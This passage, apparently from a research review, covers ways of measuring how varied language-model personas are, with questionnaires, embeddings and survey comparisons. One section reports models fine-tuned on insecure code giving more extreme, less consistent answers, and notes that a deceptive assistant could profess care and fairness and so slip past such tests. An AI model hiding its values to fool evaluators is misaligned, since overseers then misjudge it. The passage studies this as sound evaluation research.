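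This is compatible with a change in persona vectors. The singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions, but not which directions, so two models with identical singular values in every matrix can turn the same persona prompts into quite different activations. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) warns against using statistics of the weights as evidence that alignment training is shallow or deep, and argues that rank measures need a comparison with random updates. The same caution applies to inferring a model's range of characters from its weights without using persona prompts.

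## Measuring diversity from answers and text

Researchers can give every persona the same questionnaire or collect text that the model writes in character. Both methods measure behaviour more directly than counting directions in a model's activations, and neither needs access to the weights. Costa and Vicente could therefore give questionnaires to four model families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although they examined the activations of only one.

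### Turning answers into a table

A questionnaire produces a table with one row per persona and one column per item, and each cell holds the persona's average rating. Centring and counting then work as they do for activations. For text, a separate embedding model first turns each passage into a vector. Xiao and colleagues, for example, asked every persona for three self-introductions, embedded the first 512 characters of each and averaged the three vectors.

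The columns of such a table mean the same thing for every model, so researchers can use them to compare unrelated models, unlike raw activations. But the choice of questions limits which differences the participation ratio (PR) can detect. The moral questionnaire that Costa and Vicente used has six items for each of five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If scores on the items within each foundation rose and fell together, and the foundations varied independently and by equal amounts, the PR would be 5. It would still be 5 if the characters also differed in humour, knowledge and ambition, because no item covers those traits.

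Embeddings do not depend on a list of items, but they mix what a character says with how it says it, so a higher PR may come from a wider vocabulary.

### More extreme and less repeatable answers

Costa and Vicente gave the 30 moral items to 100 personas and repeated every question ten times, with little randomness in the sampling. This produced about 30,000 ratings for each version of each model. They compared the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code, which served as the benign control.

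After training on insecure code, all four models chose the ends of the scale more often. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, while the control's share was 48%. Costa and Vicente measured the overall change in ratings with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. It averaged 2.03 bits between the originals and the insecure-code versions, 0.57 bits between the originals and the controls, and 0.19 bits among the originals themselves.

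The personas' ratings also moved further apart. For each item, Costa and Vicente took the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings, then averaged over the items. This spread rose by an average of 70% after insecure fine-tuning, with a range of 37% to 112%. It was higher than the control's in every family. If every item changed by the same factor, a 70% rise would nearly triple the total variance.

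At the same time, the personas became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define consistency as 1 divided by the average standard deviation across repetitions of the same question to the same persona. On average, it fell by 75% in the insecure versions, which means that the typical variation between repetitions quadrupled. In the controls it fell by 60%, so the variation rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. Fine-tuning of either kind therefore caused much of the instability, but harmful data made it considerably worse.

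Ratings also tended to change by larger amounts in the insecure versions. Among questions whose repeated ratings were not all identical, 67–71% in the controls varied by a single point, such as from 3 to 4. In the insecure versions, 49–74% varied by two points or more, so a character's ratings were more likely to express different opinions.

Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a 44-item personality questionnaire and found similar effects.

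| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings at the ends of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality ratings at the ends of the scale | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Change in spread between personas, personality | – | +1% | +88% |
| Change in consistency, personality | – | −57% | −77% |
| Moral answers that varied by 4 points or more, out of 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 109 |

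The control's moral answers became more extreme but its personality answers did not, so the effect of harmless training depends on the questionnaire. The effect of insecure code appeared in both questionnaires. A lost ability to follow the response format does not explain these results, because all three versions of GPT-4o answered correctly 300 times out of 300 when Costa and Vicente asked them to look up numbers from 0 to 5 in a shuffled table.

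Less repeatable answers add noise to each persona's average, which increases the spread between personas, but this noise probably explains only a small part of the 70% rise. In the original DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, the spread was 0.79 points and the typical standard deviation between repetitions was about 0.25. Quadrupling that standard deviation would add about 0.09 to the variance of an average of ten ratings, which would increase the spread by only about 7%.

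The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Costa and Vicente also gave Qwen3.5 and the smaller Qwen3.6 lighter training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The spread rose by 4–16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their standard errors. Training on good medical advice lowered the spread by 2% in one model and 13% in the other. The heavier training in the main experiment may therefore account for much of the 70% rise, although the datasets also differed.

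### Why the spread can grow as characters become coarser

The spread of the characters' answers can grow even as their opinions become less diverse. Suppose the tour guide, jester, judge and hermit rate a statement 1, 2, 3 and 4 before fine-tuning and 0, 0, 5 and 5 afterwards. The standard deviation more than doubles, from 1.12 to 2.5, but the number of distinct opinions falls from four to two because the tour guide now agrees with the jester, and the judge with the hermit.

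Costa and Vicente interpret the extreme ratings as a loss of nuance. They computed PR only for the activations, so we don't know whether the questionnaire answers also vary along fewer directions. Extreme ratings could raise or lower PR. For example, if some characters agreed strongly with every item and the rest disagreed strongly with every item, the ratings for all items would rise and fall together and PR would be 1.

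PR could also rise when the characters have only lost their intermediate opinions, and a researcher could then report a gain in dimensions. Suppose the ratings on 30 items follow bell curves of equal width, and every pair of items has a correlation of 0.5. Then PR is 30² / (30 + 870 × 0.5²) = 3.6. If fine-tuning then pushes every rating to the nearer end of the scale, and the bell curves are centred on the middle of the scale, a correlation r becomes (2/π) arcsin r. The correlation of 0.5 falls to 1/3, and PR nearly doubles to 7.1. Correlations fall because pushing a rating to the end of the scale changes it by an amount that varies from item to item, much as adding noise would.

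The published questionnaire data could show which of these happened. Reporting the number of answer options in use alongside PR would help. Xiao and colleagues measure this number with the inverse Simpson index, calculated for each item from the share of personas choosing each option. In the example with four personas, the index falls from 4 to 2.

Costa and Vicente also used the moral questionnaire to test whether fine-tuning had just made the models adopt a toxic character they could already play. They had the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 play eight such characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. These characters scored low on care and fairness. The insecure versions, answering without a role, still scored high on both, and scored higher on other moral foundations than before fine-tuning.

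Costa and Vicente take this as evidence that fine-tuning does not select a toxic persona, but it is evidence only against personas like these eight, most of which are openly cruel or intolerant. A deceptive assistant would presumably claim to value care and fairness, and its answers might look much more like those of the insecure models.

### Diversity within models, between models and overall

Researchers often have many text responses from each of several models, and a single PR for the whole collection can hide where the variety comes from. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compute PR at three scales taken from ecology. The within-model PR is computed on each model's responses separately, then averaged over models. The between-model PR uses only each model's average vector. The pooled PR is computed on all the responses together.

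For example, suppose one model's responses vary only in warmth, by 3 points either side of their average. A second model's responses vary only in formality, by the same amount, and are on average 6 points more menacing than the first model's.

| Scale | Total variance | PR |
|---|---|---|
| Within models (average) | 9 | 1 |
| Between models | 9 | 1 |
| Pooled | 18 | 2.67 |

Unlike the variances, the PRs are not additive. Each model varies in only one way, but the pooled responses vary in warmth, formality and menace.

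The within-model PR is the most useful one for studying fine-tuning. With only an original model and one fine-tuned copy, the between-model PR is always 1. The pooled PR could rise because the copy varies in ways the original doesn't, even if it varies in fewer ways overall.

The same arithmetic works with personas as the groups instead of models. The within-persona PR describes how one character's answers vary, and the between-persona PR is the count of differences between characters discussed in earlier sections. Pooling would mix the two, so a model could appear to have more characters because its jester's answers had become erratic.

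### Tightly clustered in many directions

Schaeffer and colleagues used these measures to re-examine the "Artificial Hivemind", a 2025 claim by Jiang and colleagues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

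In the new study, 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. The models had no personas, and the study compares them with each other rather than with their earlier versions. Within models, metaphors about time were the most alike, with an average cosine of 0.854, yet they also had the highest within-model PR.

These results are compatible because most of the metaphors shared one idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The small remaining differences pointed in many directions, perhaps because there are many ways to word a sentence about a river.

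This effect can be large. Suppose the responses on one topic all use the same idea and differ only in wording, with a variance of 1 along each of 40 directions. Total variance and PR are then both 40. Suppose the responses on a second topic have the same variation in wording but also express several distinct ideas, which add a variance of 20 along each of two further directions. Total variance is now 80, but PR is only 80² / (2 × 20² + 40) = 7.6. The topic with more ideas has a lower PR because the differences between ideas concentrate half of the total variance in two directions.

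PR could also rise sharply if fine-tuning led every persona to give the same opinion in slightly different words. Counting the ideas in the text would reveal the repetition. In a separate set of labels that gave each response one main idea, metaphors about time had an effective number of ideas of 1.63, the second lowest of the 12 topics.

Changing the prompt also raised PR much more than it raised the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the average within-model PR rose from 9.3 to 19.2 and the pooled PR from 13.8 to 44.8. Each within-model figure comes from only 50 responses. The scaling law for short lists suggests true values of roughly 11 and 31, so the real within-model increase may be nearly threefold. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

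The models may still have become more inventive. The most common idea accounted for 34% of the classifiable responses under the poet prompt, down from 48%. But the labeller failed to classify about twice as many responses as before, and these could contain rare new ideas or unclear writing.

### What counts as similar

A high similarity score means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence because answers to unrelated prompts scored close to 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Both metaphors are short, in the same language and about the same topic, so they should be fairly similar even if the models are not converging.

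They identified pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model read and label the text. Of these pairs, 32% had a cosine above 0.8 with clustering and 20% with the model's labels. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for all pairs of answers to the same prompt, under a sampling method meant to increase diversity. The original finding is therefore weaker but still holds, since same-prompt answers exceed the threshold two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

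This comparison still uses only text from models, so it includes any style they share that makes different ideas look alike. It also can't show whether people would also favour the river, a common metaphor for time since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Studies of personas need a similar reference value. If answers that readers attribute to clearly different characters have an average cosine similarity of 0.7, an average of 0.75 across all the personas would be weak evidence that the characters had merged. Researchers also need to check the threshold against human judgements, because cosine similarity predicted only moderately well whether two responses shared an idea. Given one pair of responses with the same idea and one with different ideas, the pair with the same idea would have the higher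 similarity about 73% of the time.

### Comparisons with real people

Survey data make it easier to compare models with people. *Answering the persona, not the person* described 14,000 people from 28 European countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 facts about each person, including age, education and 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 questions as that person would, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. For the 12,442 people with complete data, the PR of the answers was 9.67 for the real respondents, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

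Because the study computed PR from correlations, its figures can be converted into a typical correlation between two questions, which is about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. For example, if you know how worried someone is about climate change, it is easier to guess their view on obedience in children if they are simulated than if they are real.

Some of this gap comes from noise in the human answers. People misread questions, hesitate between two options or answer differently on another day, and these errors weaken correlations and raise PR. If only 70% of the variance in each human answer reflected a stable opinion, and errors on different questions were independent, the PR of the stable opinions would be about 7.1. GPT-5-mini's answers varied much less when it was asked again, and removing their estimated noise lowers its PR to about 4.2, which leaves a smaller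 gap. If only half of the human variance were stable, the human PR would be 4.7 and the gap would almost disappear.

The descriptions also leave out a lot. The 31 facts predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. People with the same profile disagree for reasons that the profile doesn't mention, so the models had no information about those reasons.

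The models' answers also depended heavily on whichever fact about a person most resembled the question. How much a person cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's own answers. If the answers to many questions depend mainly on a few facts, they will vary along few directions.

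Although Gemini's answers varied in fewer directions than people's, they were more spread out on six of the 15 questions, including all three about trusting others. The characters of the insecure models in Costa and Vicente's study also moved further apart while becoming coarser, but the cause may be quite different. The survey study tested two finished models, so it can't show which stage of training, if any, reduced the number of directions.

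### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

Xiao and colleagues used three measures instead of PR to compare simulated populations with people. They gave 1,144 personas the personality questionnaire and used the answers of 2,058 Americans as the reference.

Their first measure, coverage, is how much of the human range the personas reach. Each real person's answers are a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one per item. Xiao and colleagues draw a sphere around each point, with a radius equal to the distance to one of that person's nearest neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona. Uniformity compares the distance from random points to the nearest persona with the distance between neighbouring personas. It is about 0.5 when the personas are scattered irregularly and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters. Complexity is the local intrinsic dimension,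 which TwoNN also estimates.

The human answers had a complexity of 14.4, while seven of the eight main models scored between 4.6 and 7.3, even when their coverage was good. Qwen3-4B, for instance, covered 80% of the human neighbourhoods but had a complexity of only 7.3.

The exception was MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, which had a complexity of 22.3 but covered only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. It also followed its assigned personalities poorly, and its self-introductions varied almost as much within a single persona as between personas. A study that reported only a dimension count would have ranked it the most diverse model.

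The low complexity of the other models may partly come from the study's design. Xiao and colleagues assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits, and the questionnaire measures those same traits. A model that followed the trait levels closely but ignored the persona's other attributes, such as hobbies or occupation, would produce answers with about five dimensions. Ignoring those attributes would still be a failure, but a narrower one than being generally unable to play varied people.

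### Output diversity through post-training

Besides comparing models with people, Xiao and colleagues followed two models through further training. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on literary characters. They also compared Qwen3-32B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning on role-play, and with HER-32B, which had reinforcement learning as well. Both starting models were already assistants, so these comparisons don't cover the step from a pretrained model to an assistant.

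| Model | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity, personality | Complexity, moral scenarios | Complexity, self-introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 41.8 | 16.6 |
| After role-play fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 45.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 20.8 |
| After role-play fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 28.4 | 19.5 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 38.5 | 25.5 |

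On the personality questionnaire, supervised fine-tuning lowered coverage and complexity in both models. The drop was drastic in Llama, which answered 3, the middle of the scale, 83.7% of the time after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised complexity in the Qwen sequence, meaning the characters varied in more ways, but it lowered coverage further, making them less like the human sample.

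Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that training on personas narrows the population is too broad, given their results on the other tasks. The fine-tuned Llama had higher complexity than the original on 131 moral scenarios and in self-introductions, and its moral ratings covered more of the scale. The same model could therefore seem to have lost or gained diversity depending on the task.

Some of the gains may be noise. Xiao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the style of self-introductions came from differences between personas rather than between three attempts at the same persona. This share fell from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 34% to 23% and then 22% in the Qwen sequence. After reinforcement learning, the introductions had the highest complexity in the table, but less of their variation in style came from differences between personas.

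The two sequences also lack a control trained on data without personas, so the effect of role-play data can't be separated from that of further training in general. The effect of reinforcement learning is even harder to isolate, because Xiao and colleagues compared HER-32B with a model they had trained themselves to approximate its earlier, supervised stage. Differences between that model and the real supervised stage could account for some of the apparent effect.

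*Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, substantially reduced output diversity relative to supervised fine-tuning on several measures and tasks. This is compatible with the higher complexity of HER-32B, because general outputs can become more alike while characters in a role-play model become more varied. The reward may also matter more than the method, since HER-32B learned to play roles, whereas ordinary human feedback usually rewards one helpful assistant.

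The effective rank of the Tülu models' activations rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues found the reverse for complexity on the personality questionnaire. The two results may describe different things, because the Tülu activations came from web text and the reinforcement learning used answers that a program could check. Computing PR on the personality answers from each stage would remove at least one difference, since Xiao and colleagues report a local dimension instead of an overall count.
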